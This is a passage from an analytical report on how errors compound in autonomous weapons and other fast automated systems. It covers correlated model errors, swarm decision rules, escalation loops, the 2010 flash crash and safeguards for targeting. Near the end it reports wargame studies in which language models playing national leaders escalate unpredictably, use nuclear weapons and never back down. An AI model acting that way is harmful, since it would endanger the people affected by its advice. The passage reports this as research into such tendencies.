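Much of the other evidence comes from language models, which matter here because decision-support systems such as Maven have begun to use them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, since two good models that agreed on the true answer would both be marked wrong. If the pattern is real, replacing weak models with strong ones makes each model more accurate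 but reduces how much a vote among them improves on a single model.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors. Another likely cause is that weak models had as many votes as strong ones, which would have lowered the result even if the errors had been independent.

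The evidence conflicts on whether models from different suppliers make more independent errors. Bugaud found that related models shared more mistakes, as did Kim and colleagues. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and could not distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones, because all the models tended to err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers and found no consistent benefit from mixing families. It also found that training the same model again from a different random starting point added only 0.11 of an independent voter. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on calculation problems and argues that mixing them could still help.

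These correlations are too high to assume that errors are independent without measuring them, but they do not transfer directly to drones, because all the models in each study received the same question or image. Drones with identical software can look at an object from different sides, so a shadow that misleads one may not mislead another. A group of five drones running the same program could therefore be more reliable than five different programs that share a single view. Armed forces and manufacturers do not appear to have published such a comparison for target recognition.

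### Committing once a quorum agrees

A vote works best when every member has an answer at the same time. In many animal groups, members instead collect evidence at different times, share it, and commit once enough of them agree. The number that must agree is called a quorum, and designers of robot swarms have borrowed the idea.

When part of a honeybee colony leaves its nest, several hundred scouts look for a new one. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns and dances to show where it is. Other scouts fly there, inspect it themselves and may dance for it too. Better sites get more dancing, so they attract scouts faster. Once about 10 to 15 scouts are at one site together, the bees begin preparing the swarm to leave, even if some scouts still favour another site.

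A simple model shows why quorum size matters. Scouts report one at a time, each report has a two-in-three chance of favouring the better of two sites, and the group commits to the first site to collect enough reports.

| Quorum | Chance of choosing the worse site | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 3 | 21% | 4 |
| 5 | 14% | 7 |
| 10 | 6% | 15 |

The gain from each additional report shrinks, as it did when a single machine raised its threshold. A quorum is also less efficient than Wald's test, which needs an average of 14 reports of the same quality to reduce the error rate to 3 percent. Wald's test weighs the reports for one site against those for the other, whereas a quorum counts only the supporters of one site. Bees partly make up for this with a stop signal, in which a scout butts its head against a bee dancing for a rival site. Stop signals make the decision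 slower but more accurate.

Ants adjust this compromise to their circumstances. Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003), in *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, found that colonies of a small rock-dwelling species chose a new nest faster but less well in harsh conditions than in mild ones. The ants had found all the nests before they started to move, so their mistakes came from poor judgement, not from an incomplete search. In harsh conditions they committed to a nest at a lower quorum and relied more on the judgement of individual ants.

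Kevin Passino and Thomas Seeley found a similar trade-off in 2006 simulations of honeybees. A small quorum made the swarm decide faster but more likely to choose a poor site, and the quorum that real bees use was a reasonable compromise. *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues, 2009) compared insect colonies with primate brains. In both, separate populations of insects or nerve cells build up evidence for each option, and the first population to reach a threshold decides the outcome. The drift-diffusion model described earlier therefore also applies to groups, with some changes.

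A group that decides faster is not always less accurate. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* found that sending out more scouts made a simulated colony of 100 ants both faster and more accurate at some settings. The trade-off appeared only at others, for example when the quorum was small. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports an experiment in which colonies chose more accurately when the nests differed in more ways, and took no longer to choose. *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* (Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks, 2010) found that ants could benefit from exploring their surroundings before they had to move. In each case the group had more or clearer evidence. A better camera can make a single machine both faster and more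 accurate for the same reason.

The comparison with weapons has limits because a nest site does not move, a swarm of bees can take hours or days to choose one, and no enemy builds false nests to deceive the bees.

### How many neighbours each robot hears

In a 2016 study, Gabriele Valentini and colleagues tested group decisions with 100 Kilobots, simple robots about 3 cm wide. The robots had to agree on the better of two sites. Each robot visited a site and then broadcast its preference, continuing for longer if the site was good. It then adopted the majority preference among the neighbours it had heard. Hearing more neighbours made the swarm faster but less accurate, and the number of neighbours heard affected this trade-off more than anything else the researchers studied.

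Listening to more neighbours magnifies small majorities. If 55 percent of the broadcasts favour one site, a robot that hears a single neighbour adopts that preference 55 percent of the time. This rises to 59 percent for a robot that follows the majority of five neighbours, and to 69 percent for one that follows the majority of 25. The swarm therefore agrees sooner. But if the worse site happens to have 55 percent of the early broadcasts, the same effect helps it win before differences in quality have had time to matter.

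Too much communication can also make it hard for a group to change its decision. Mohamed Talamali and colleagues reported in 2021 that a swarm of robots detected when a better option became available more reliably if each robot could communicate only over a short distance. They confirmed the effect with 50 Kilobots. With long-range communication, the few robots that had found the new option received messages from so many others that still favored the old one that they soon switched back. A group of weapons could have the same problem if one machine detected a soldier surrendering while the rest still reported him as a fighter.

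*Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2017) found that bees choose nest sites best when they signal at an intermediate frequency. When signals are rare, the bees struggle to agree on any site, and when signals are very frequent, they commit to mediocre sites that they discovered early.

These experiments involved slow robots choosing between artificial options in a laboratory. The robot groups were larger than the coordinated groups of three to twenty-five drones known from Ukraine. The experiments are useful evidence about how a communication rule affects a decision, but they don't provide error rates for any weapon.

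### Copied reports

Sharing reports gives each machine more evidence only if the reports contain independent observations. If machines copy one another's conclusions, a few early mistakes can determine the outcome for the whole group.

Economists call this process an "information cascade". In a simple example, several drones classify an object in turn. Each takes one reading, which is right two times in three, and also receives the earlier drones' reports. The first two drones wrongly report "target". Even if the third drone's own reading is "not a target", the two earlier reports outweigh it, so the drone reports "target" as well. The same is true of every later drone, so these reports add no new evidence, although they look like further confirmation to an observer.

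If the first two reports disagree, they cancel out and the next two drones start afresh. A group of 101 drones that copy in this way therefore falls into a wrong cascade 20 percent of the time, while a majority vote on their 101 separate readings would be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time. Copying wastes nearly all of the group's evidence because the first few drones quickly decide for the whole group.

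Scout bees reduce this risk by inspecting a site before they dance for it. The dance directs other scouts to the site, but how long they dance depends on what they find there. Similarly, a drone can use another drone's warning to decide where to look and still require the same amount of evidence before it reports a target. This takes extra time, and when the system must respond quickly, designers may be tempted to count the warning itself as evidence. The second Patriot battery's report in April 2003, described earlier, added little independent evidence.

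### Counting one observation twice

Data fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one estimate. It can go wrong even if no report is falsified and every machine calculates correctly, because one observation may arrive by several routes and be counted more than once. Engineers sometimes call this "data incest".

Suppose drone A sees a vehicle and sends its reading to drones B and C, which have not seen the vehicle. Both include A's reading in the estimates they pass on to drone D. If D treats the two estimates as independent, it counts A's reading twice. If D also receives the reading directly from A, it counts it three times.

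The error grows quickly because the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose 5 percent of vehicles in the area are valid targets and A's reading favours "target" by 5 to 1.

| Times D counts A's reading | Probability of "target" that D calculates |
|---|---|
| Once | 21% |
| Twice | 57% |
| Three times | 87% |

The correct figure is 21 percent in every row. A system that fires at 80 percent would hold fire after counting the reading once and shoot after counting it three times. If D then sends its result back to A, and A combines it with its own estimate, the confidence can keep rising without any new observation.

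Counting the same measurement more than once also makes a position estimate seem more accurate than it is. If a sensor's typical error is 10 m, averaging four independent measurements reduces it to 5 m. Averaging four copies of one measurement leaves it at 10 m, but software that treats the copies as independent will report 5 m. If the same vehicle is then detected 12 m from its estimated position, the software may fail to match it to the existing track and create a second one.

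Counting near-identical programs as separate voters has a similar effect. Five of the 17 programs in Bugaud's study came from one family, so that family had almost a third of the votes in an ordinary vote, even though its programs provided largely the same evidence. When Bugaud gave each family one vote, weighted by the family's accuracy, the group recovered 26 percent of the cases in which the majority had outvoted the best program. But the change also made answers to easy questions slightly worse, probably because weak families had more influence. There were far more easy questions, so the simplest version of the correction brought no overall gain on that set.

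A system can also make the opposite mistake and discard a report as a copy when it comes from a separate observation. The system then loses real evidence, which leads to delays and missed targets.

### Machines that get in each other's way

Adding machines can also reduce a group's performance if they compete for space, radio time or targets. One drone can block another's view or force it to turn away from the object it is examining.

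Radio time matters most when the time budget is short. If machines take turns sending a 10-millisecond message on one channel, a group of five needs 50 milliseconds for everyone to report, and a group of 100 needs one second. That would use half the two-second budget in the earlier airfield example. The larger group would collect more reports but might have to decide before receiving them all.

Machines can also choose the same target. If ten interceptors each pick one of ten incoming drones at random, an average of 3.5 drones will have no interceptor. Every interceptor may have identified its target correctly, but the result for the defenders is the same as if the group had missed those drones.

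*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise between teams from American military academies, with up to 25 drones on each side. Teams did better when software prevented two of their drones from pursuing the same opponent than when each drone pursued the nearest opponent. This coordination depends on communication, so it competes with other messages for radio time.

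### Sudden changes with group size

Researchers mostly from the US Naval Postgraduate School simulated underwater vehicles searching an area while some of the vehicles were lost. When the vehicles shared their findings, coverage rose steeply as the group's effective size grew, then levelled off near 100 percent at a fairly distinct point. Effective size depends on the vehicles' speed and sensor range as well as their number. Without sharing, coverage rose more gradually, and full coverage required an effective size about ten times as large. A small trial of such a group could therefore be a poor guide to how a larger one would perform.

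The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the results of their simulated battle between attacking and defending drones, although the paper also describes sharp limits between success and failure in that battle. The curve predicts that about 80 percent of the attackers survive at half the effective size, 50 percent at the full effective size, and still 20 percent at double, which is about where the paper's rule of thumb puts the defenders' victory.

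None of the three simulated scenarios includes misidentification. In the battle, every drone knows which side the others are on and fires at the nearest enemy. In the search, a vehicle never overlooks an object in an area it has scanned or reports one that isn't there. In the third scenario, defenders chase scattering drones and always know exactly where they all are. The simulations also assume perfect communication wherever machines share information, so copied or delayed reports cannot cause errors. Clark and colleagues present their results as properties of the models and leave comparison with real drones to later work.

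Leaving out misidentification may make larger groups look better than they are. In the earlier example, five machines that can each fire alone find nearly every target, but they also fire at 41 percent of the non-targets they examine. Ten such machines examining the same objects find hardly any more targets, but fire at 65 percent of the non-targets.

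## How fast systems on opposing sides react to each other

Enemy machines don't share designs, messages or rules for firing, as machines on the same side can, but they do respond to each other's actions. Suppose two air-defence systems face each other across a border. The northern one mistakes a flock of birds for a missile and fires an interceptor. The southern one detects the launch, treats it as an attack and fires at the northern launcher. The northern system detects that missile and fires back twice.

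The first identification was wrong, but the later missiles were real and both systems identified them correctly. After one false positive, each side's response gives the other a valid target, so error rates measured on single objects don't show how likely two systems are to start a fight.

### A simple model of escalation

Suppose every response is *k* times as large as the action before it. If the first action has size 1, then

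size of the *n*th response = *k*ⁿ

The numbers that follow are invented. Each system responds within half a second, and a person needs 30 seconds to understand what is happening and stop it, so 60 responses pass first. If *k* is 1.2, the last of them is more than 50,000 times as large as the first action. If *k* is 0.9, it is about one five-hundredth as large and the exchange has practically died out. (It can still do damage on the way, since all the actions together add up to ten times the first.)

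| Time between responses | Responses in 30 seconds | Size of the last one, *k* = 0.9 | Size of the last one, *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 60 | 0.002 | 56,000 |
| 5 s | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 30 s | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Speed does not cause escalation by itself, but it leaves no time to correct a system that escalates. An exchange with a *k* of 1.2 grows at any speed, and one with a *k* of 0.9 ends sooner if the machines are fast.

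An exchange can escalate even if one side responds with less force than it receives. If one side answers every action with 1.5 times as much force and the other with 0.8 times as much, each full round multiplies the force by 1.2. The exchange would shrink only if the second side responded with less than two-thirds of the force used against it. Neither side can measure this combined effect in advance, because a proper test would need both systems.

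In a harmless example from 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers drove up the price of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, by reacting to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the listings and worked out that one program set its price at 1.27 times the other's, while the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's. The prices rose by about 27 percent a day, and the more expensive copy went from $2.2 million to $23.7 million in ten days. Either seller had plenty of time to step in, but apparently neither was checking the prices.

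### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide the best-documented case of fast programs reacting to one another. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report by the US stock-market and futures-market regulators (the SEC and the CFTC), describes how share indices already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes.

The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official sequence of events at length, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds further timings. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold most positions only briefly.

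| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading |
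| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the program sold faster. The fund had once spread a sale of similar size over five hours, partly by hand.

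The model above gives a rough estimate of this loop's strength. If each contract the program sold changed hands five times in the next minute, each sale would add 0.45 of a contract to the program's next sales, so *k* would be 0.45. The loop would then nearly double the fund's selling, but it could not grow without limit by itself unless each contract changed hands more than 11 times a minute. The crash also required other sellers and a shortage of buyers. According to FOW, waiting orders to buy the E-mini had fallen from $6 billion that morning to $58 million by 2:45.

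CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, disputed the importance of the fund's sale, saying it made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while it lasted. The second figure mostly follows from the program's instructions, and neither figure measures the sale against the number of willing buyers.

The high-frequency programs do not seem to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the programs' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Over the four days studied, the firms that normally stood between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. A 2014 version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao,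 with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Fast programs had responded to his orders as if they were real.

The pause came from an automatic safeguard. According to CME Group, the E-mini had just fallen 12.75 points, more than 1 percent of its value, in about half a second. For the next five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody could trade. Most people could not have worked out what had happened in that time, but new buy orders could arrive before any program traded again. In slides presented later that month, the SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause. Prices might have recovered without the pause, and a single event can't rule that out.

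Safeguards at individual firms had a worse effect. As prices fell, some firms' programs shut themselves down, others stopped buying, and buyers for some shares disappeared. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### Where the comparison with war fails

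Nobody can pause two armies the way an exchange can stop all its participants at once, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) describes how trading halted across the whole market four times in March 2020, under rules that all American exchanges share. Markets also contain people who profit by buying when prices fall too far, which pushes prices back up. War has no equally dependable stabilizing force.

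Physical delays make war slower than trading. A missile flying at 800 m/s takes 50 seconds to cover 40 km. If each side responds only when something hits it, a person who needs 30 seconds can intervene before the first response. Most of that delay disappears if each side responds as soon as its radar detects a launch, and at very short range the delay is small anyway.

Limited munitions would stop the growth, but possibly too late to help. If two sides have 1,000 missiles between them and the exchange starts with one, they would run out in about 15 seconds with a *k* of 1.2 and a response every half-second. The exchange could not grow to 50,000 times its original size, but it would end before the person could stop it.

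### The "flash war" argument

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, asks whether there could be a "flash war". He argues that each side has to speed up to keep pace with the other, until their weapons interact "so fast that they escalate in ways that humans really struggle to control". Scharre also warned in his 2016 report that many weapons of the same type could fail at once. An opponent's response would add to the damage.

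Michael Horowitz, co-author of the nine-country survey on automation bias, is more concerned with how fear of speed affects people. In a talk summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he treats greater speed and reduced human control as two separate features of autonomous weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his point that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker victory or quicker defeat.

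*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how the danger of a quick defeat could affect crisis stability, a situation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may fear having no time for a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It may then plan to launch them as soon as sensors indicate an attack, or authorise local commanders to launch them. Either policy would raise the risk of nuclear war, even if no autonomous weapon misfired.

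Horowitz also sets out the case against this worry. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have reasons not to hand nuclear decisions to unreliable programs. War plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat. Faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. He expects states that trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with automation than states that doubt it, but he acknowledges that no empirical evidence settles the question. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the subject had received little systematic attention.

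Other sceptics doubt that war will reach machine speed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that such war "is just 10 years away, and it always will be", and points out that armed forces have become more dependent on information systems while their wars have become longer and harder to coordinate. This doubt applies less to air defence, where machines have fired by themselves for decades, but it still applies to the flash war, since no public record describes two autonomous forces escalating against each other.

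Arguments from history also need care. Some accounts of July 1914 blame railway timetables, which supposedly left leaders no time to reconsider once mobilisation had begun. Gavin (2017) warns that there are "far too many omitted variables and confounding factors" to compare technologies a century apart. Comparing a stock exchange with a battlefield raises the same problem.

In wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less strongly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, which suggests a lower *k* for drones. An article in The Forge, an Australian military education site, cites these wargames but argues that drones are escalatory, because leaders take more risks when no pilot can die. Both could be true, in which case drones would cause more confrontations but each would be less likely to grow.

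Its examples also show that conflicts can escalate without fast machines, through decisions made by people. On 10 February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone and bombed the Syrian base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, President Trump ordered a strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States launched a cyberattack on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. If a program had carried out the response, there would have been no time to cancel the strike.

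The Forge also counts the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as escalatory, because Iran's leaders took the mistake for a deliberate attack and called for more fighting against America. But the incident did not start a wider war, and about two weeks later Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

### Wargames with automated forces

In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which Wong, Yurchak and colleagues describe a wargame set in a future East Asian crisis. Human players acted as governments whose forces included autonomous systems. They chose how much autonomy to give these systems and sometimes changed the level to show resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

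The use of autonomy as a signal is the more interesting result. A government that switches its defences to automatic to show that it is serious also gives up time to correct mistakes. But a wargame with imagined weapons can show only that such a sequence is plausible. Its designers decide how the weapons behave, so the game can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

More recent experiments let language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and the increases were hard to predict. A few runs ended in the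 use of nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, and a government would be unlikely to use such a model for advice.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had models simulate the same teams. The models' overall choices were broadly similar to the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably. The human comparison is useful because a high rate of escalation might be due more to the scenario than to the model.

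In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes carried out a harsher action than the model had chosen. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the games, and no model ever surrendered or gave way completely. Models more often answered threats by escalating than by complying.

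In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known final turn approached. The deadline limited the number of moves left but did not reduce the computing time for each move. The result is therefore about incentives near a deadline and does not show how a system behaves when it has too little time to compute a move.

None of these experiments with language models tests the flash war argument directly. They measure something like *k*, the strength of each response to the last, but each turn represents a day or a diplomatic move, and no human supervisor has to intervene in time. The models also risk nothing and may treat the crisis as fiction, and the list of actions makes nuclear weapons easy to choose. By October 2026 the companies had replaced even the models in Payne's study with more capable ones, which may behave differently. The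 games are useful for finding bad tendencies before anyone connects a model to a real command system, but the percentages they produce are not forecasts of war.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported the warnings to his superiors as a malfunction rather than an attack. He was right, as the system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

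Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. The evidence fitted a malfunction much better than an attack, and the base rate of nuclear attacks was extremely low. He also had a few minutes to decide, because a missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Soviet ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, later showed no missiles.

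Petrov's report kept the false alarm from reaching his superiors as a confirmed attack when they had only minutes to respond. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine, but that is uncertain, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors would also have had to believe the alarm.

A single success proves that a person can catch such an error, but it is almost no evidence of how often people do. A watch officer who caught only 5 percent of false alarms would have one chance in 20 of catching the first. The American warning system also produced serious false alarms in 1979, when data from an exercise entered the live system, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. Crews caught both by checking other sensors. Someone who caught only 37 percent of false alarms would have about one chance in 20 of catching all three. The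 cases are also a biased sample, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

Like Petrov, the crew of USS Vincennes had several minutes to decide, but they made the opposite decision. Petrov was not under fire, and he had evidence independent of the system that raised the alarm.

Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a modern warning program on simulated attacks because there are no real ones, so it would not be tested on a real attack until one happened. After a long period without false alarms, a future watch officer could come to trust the program more than Petrov trusted Oko.

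### Automated cyber defence

Computer networks also have defences that act before a person can. A program that detects an intruder may block an address, disconnect a machine or delete a file within a second. False alarms are a severe problem because attacks are very rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) imagined a network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. If a detector finds all 20 but also flags one harmless record in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of the records it flags belong to attacks. To raise that share to 67 percent, it could flag only one harmless record in 100,000.

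Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed security analysts for *99% False Positives* (2022) and found that many useless alarms were technically correct. The program had detected the behaviour it was looking for, but an employee had a legitimate reason for it. More computing would not remove these alarms, because the program would need to know the employee's reason, which analysts often find out by asking.

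An automatic response to a false alarm can cause more damage than many attacks. On 21 April 2010, an update made McAfee's antivirus program mistake an essential Windows XP file for a virus and quarantine it. Thousands of computers began restarting over and over, and they failed together because they had all received the same update.

Such a defence is unlikely to start an escalating exchange if it only disconnects its owner's machine. The attacker then has nothing to respond to, so *k* is close to zero, and the owner can reconnect the machine if the alarm was false. A program that strikes back is far more dangerous. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so an automatic counterattack could hit a hospital in a third country, whose own defences might then respond. Electronic signals cross the world in a fraction of a second, so distance delays these attacks far less than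 it delays missiles.

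## Ways to limit errors without giving up speed

A missile strike is irreversible, unlike disconnecting a computer, so safeguards on weapons have to work before impact. Most of them restrict what the machine may attack, how much evidence it needs, or how much damage it can do before someone steps in, without slowing its computing.

### Limits on area, time and target type

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Limits on area, duration and target type narrow the possibilities and prevent false positives by reducing the number of non-targets the system examines. They don't improve its ability to recognize targets. Suppose software labels 1 percent of civilian vehicles as targets. On average, a drone that examines 500 civilian vehicles across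 a district will mislabel five, while one that examines 10 along a line of trenches will mislabel one in every ten flights.

A time limit reduces the risk of acting on old information, since a commander who saw an empty road at noon knows much less about it by three o'clock. A limit on target type helps most when the permitted targets are easy to distinguish from other objects, as with the radar transmitters that the Harpy attacks. The Patriot software's overly broad description of a missile helped cause the Tornado shootdown, which is good evidence for defining target types narrowly.

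All of these limits cost missed targets. A tank that leaves the area, or arrives after the authorisation has expired, escapes.

### Instructions set in advance

In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired general Eric Wesley and defence company head Aaron Poynton imagine a commander who lets a system attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour. The commander sets its boundaries, the confidence it needs before firing and when it must abort. Wesley and Poynton compare this with an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm the machine's choice. They argue that the operator's click may become a "ritual", and that the commander's earlier decision involves more real judgement.

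Research on human approval supports the argument that a click to approve adds almost nothing when the reviewer has no time and no separate evidence. The evidence that algorithms recognize targets more accurately than people is weaker. It compares a standard under which a tank gunner who identified 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards could count as ready for battle with experimental algorithms that scored about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. Neither figure separates false positives from false negatives, and nobody was trying to deceive the gunner or the algorithm.

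Advance instructions reduce the errors people make in haste, but they can't cover what nobody foresaw. The fund whose sales helped set off the 2010 stock-market crash had given its program advance instructions, but they set no limit on price or time. It is therefore at least as important to specify when a system must stop as when it may fire.

### A higher threshold for firing than for taking cover

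The best threshold depends on how bad each error is, so a single system should have several. Suppose again that 5 percent of the objects it examines are real threats. If taking cover needlessly is a quarter as bad as failing to take cover from a real attack, people should take cover once the evidence favours "threat" by 4.75 to 1. If shooting the wrong object is ten times as bad as missing a real threat, the weapon should fire only once the evidence favours "threat" by 190 to 1.

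In the drift-diffusion model with *A* = *c* = 1, the evidence about a real threat reaches the alarm threshold after 0.8 seconds on average and the firing threshold after 2.6 seconds. Sounding the alarm at its own threshold therefore gives people an average of 1.8 more seconds to take cover than sounding it at the decision to fire, and the weapon doesn't fire any earlier. Mistaken tracking does even less harm than a false alarm, so tracking can begin on hardly any evidence.

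The drawback of this measure is false alarms. If the system kept watching 1,000 such objects, it would send people to the shelter for about 200 harmless ones and fire at about 5. After enough needless alarms, people may stop going to the shelter. The support for this measure is mathematical, and a field trial would be needed to show how many false alarms people tolerate.

### Reversible steps first

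A defence system can also start with a reversible step, such as sending a radio warning, turning a second sensor towards the object, or launching an interceptor that can still abort.

In the airfield example, the defenders had only 2 seconds to decide about the fast object because their weapon needed 5 seconds to take effect. If they can abort the interceptor until its last second of flight, they must still launch within 2 seconds but can keep checking for 4 more, so the irreversible decision comes after 6 seconds. This method uses up an interceptor on many false alarms, and it requires a working radio link and somewhere safe for the aborted interceptor to come down.

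Some reversible steps provide little information. A warning, for example, only helps if friends and civilians are likely to respond to it differently from an enemy. The crew of USS Vincennes took the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings as a reason for suspicion.

### Referring unclear cases to a person

A recognition system doesn't have to answer every time. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when a program should decline. It should answer only when its risk of error is below a cut-off, which depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this idea to networks that label photographs. When a network answered for only about 60 percent of the pictures, their method guaranteed, with 99.9 percent confidence, that its five best guesses would miss the right label in no more than 2 percent of its answers.

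A weapon could act at once on clear cases and refer the unclear ones to a person. Suppose a system examines 1,000 objects and would misjudge 50 of them if it decided every case itself, an error rate of 5 percent. It decides the 900 clearest cases alone, firing at some objects and sparing others, and refers the remaining 100. If *s* is the share of its 50 errors that fall among the referred cases, and *h* is the person's error rate on those cases, then

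total errors = 50 × (1 − *s*) + 100 × *h*

| Share of the machine's errors among the referred cases | Total error rate if the person misjudges 10% of them | Total error rate if the person misjudges 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 7.5% |

In the last row, the machine's uncertainty is unrelated to its errors. The referred tenth of cases contains a tenth of the errors, as it would if chosen at random, and referral raises the error rate above the machine's own 5 percent. Referral helps only if the machine would have misjudged more of the referred cases than the person does. For the careful person in the middle column, the referred cases must include more than a fifth of the machine's errors.

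Having the machine refer only some objects to a person saves a lot of time on average. If the machine takes half a second per object, the person takes 20 seconds, and 10% of objects are referred, the average is 2.5 seconds, compared with about 20 if the person reviewed everything. But the person still needs 20 seconds for each referred object, which is too long when a missile leaves only 2 seconds to respond.

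The machine's confidence scores also become a poorer guide when conditions change. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that networks' confidence scores became less trustworthy as test images grew more distorted. Suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy that causes 50 additional errors, all with high confidence scores. In the 80 percent row, with the careful person, the error rate rises from 2 percent to 7 percent, and the person sees none of the new errors.

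Staff could discover this by checking a random sample of the recorded clear cases afterwards. A sample of fifty would contain 3.3 mistakes on average instead of 0.6. This works only if someone can find out what the objects really were.

### A second, independent source

A second sensor of a different kind may catch mistakes that the first would repeat. Suppose two sensors each have false positive and false negative rates of 5 percent, and the system fires only if both report a target. With 50 targets among 1,000 objects and independent errors, precision rises from 50 to 95 percent, while the share of missed targets rises from 5 to about 10 percent. If half of each sensor's false positives have a shared cause, precision reaches only 65 percent.

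A second sensor can help catch errors, as it did when crews identified the American nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It adds weight and expense, but it need not add much delay if both sensors work at the same time.

The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would for five years require a commander or operator to verify each target with a second source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This rule might not have saved the school in Minab, because people had compiled the outdated record, so it might have counted as the second source. A stricter rule would also require the second source to be recent and separate from the one that produced the target.

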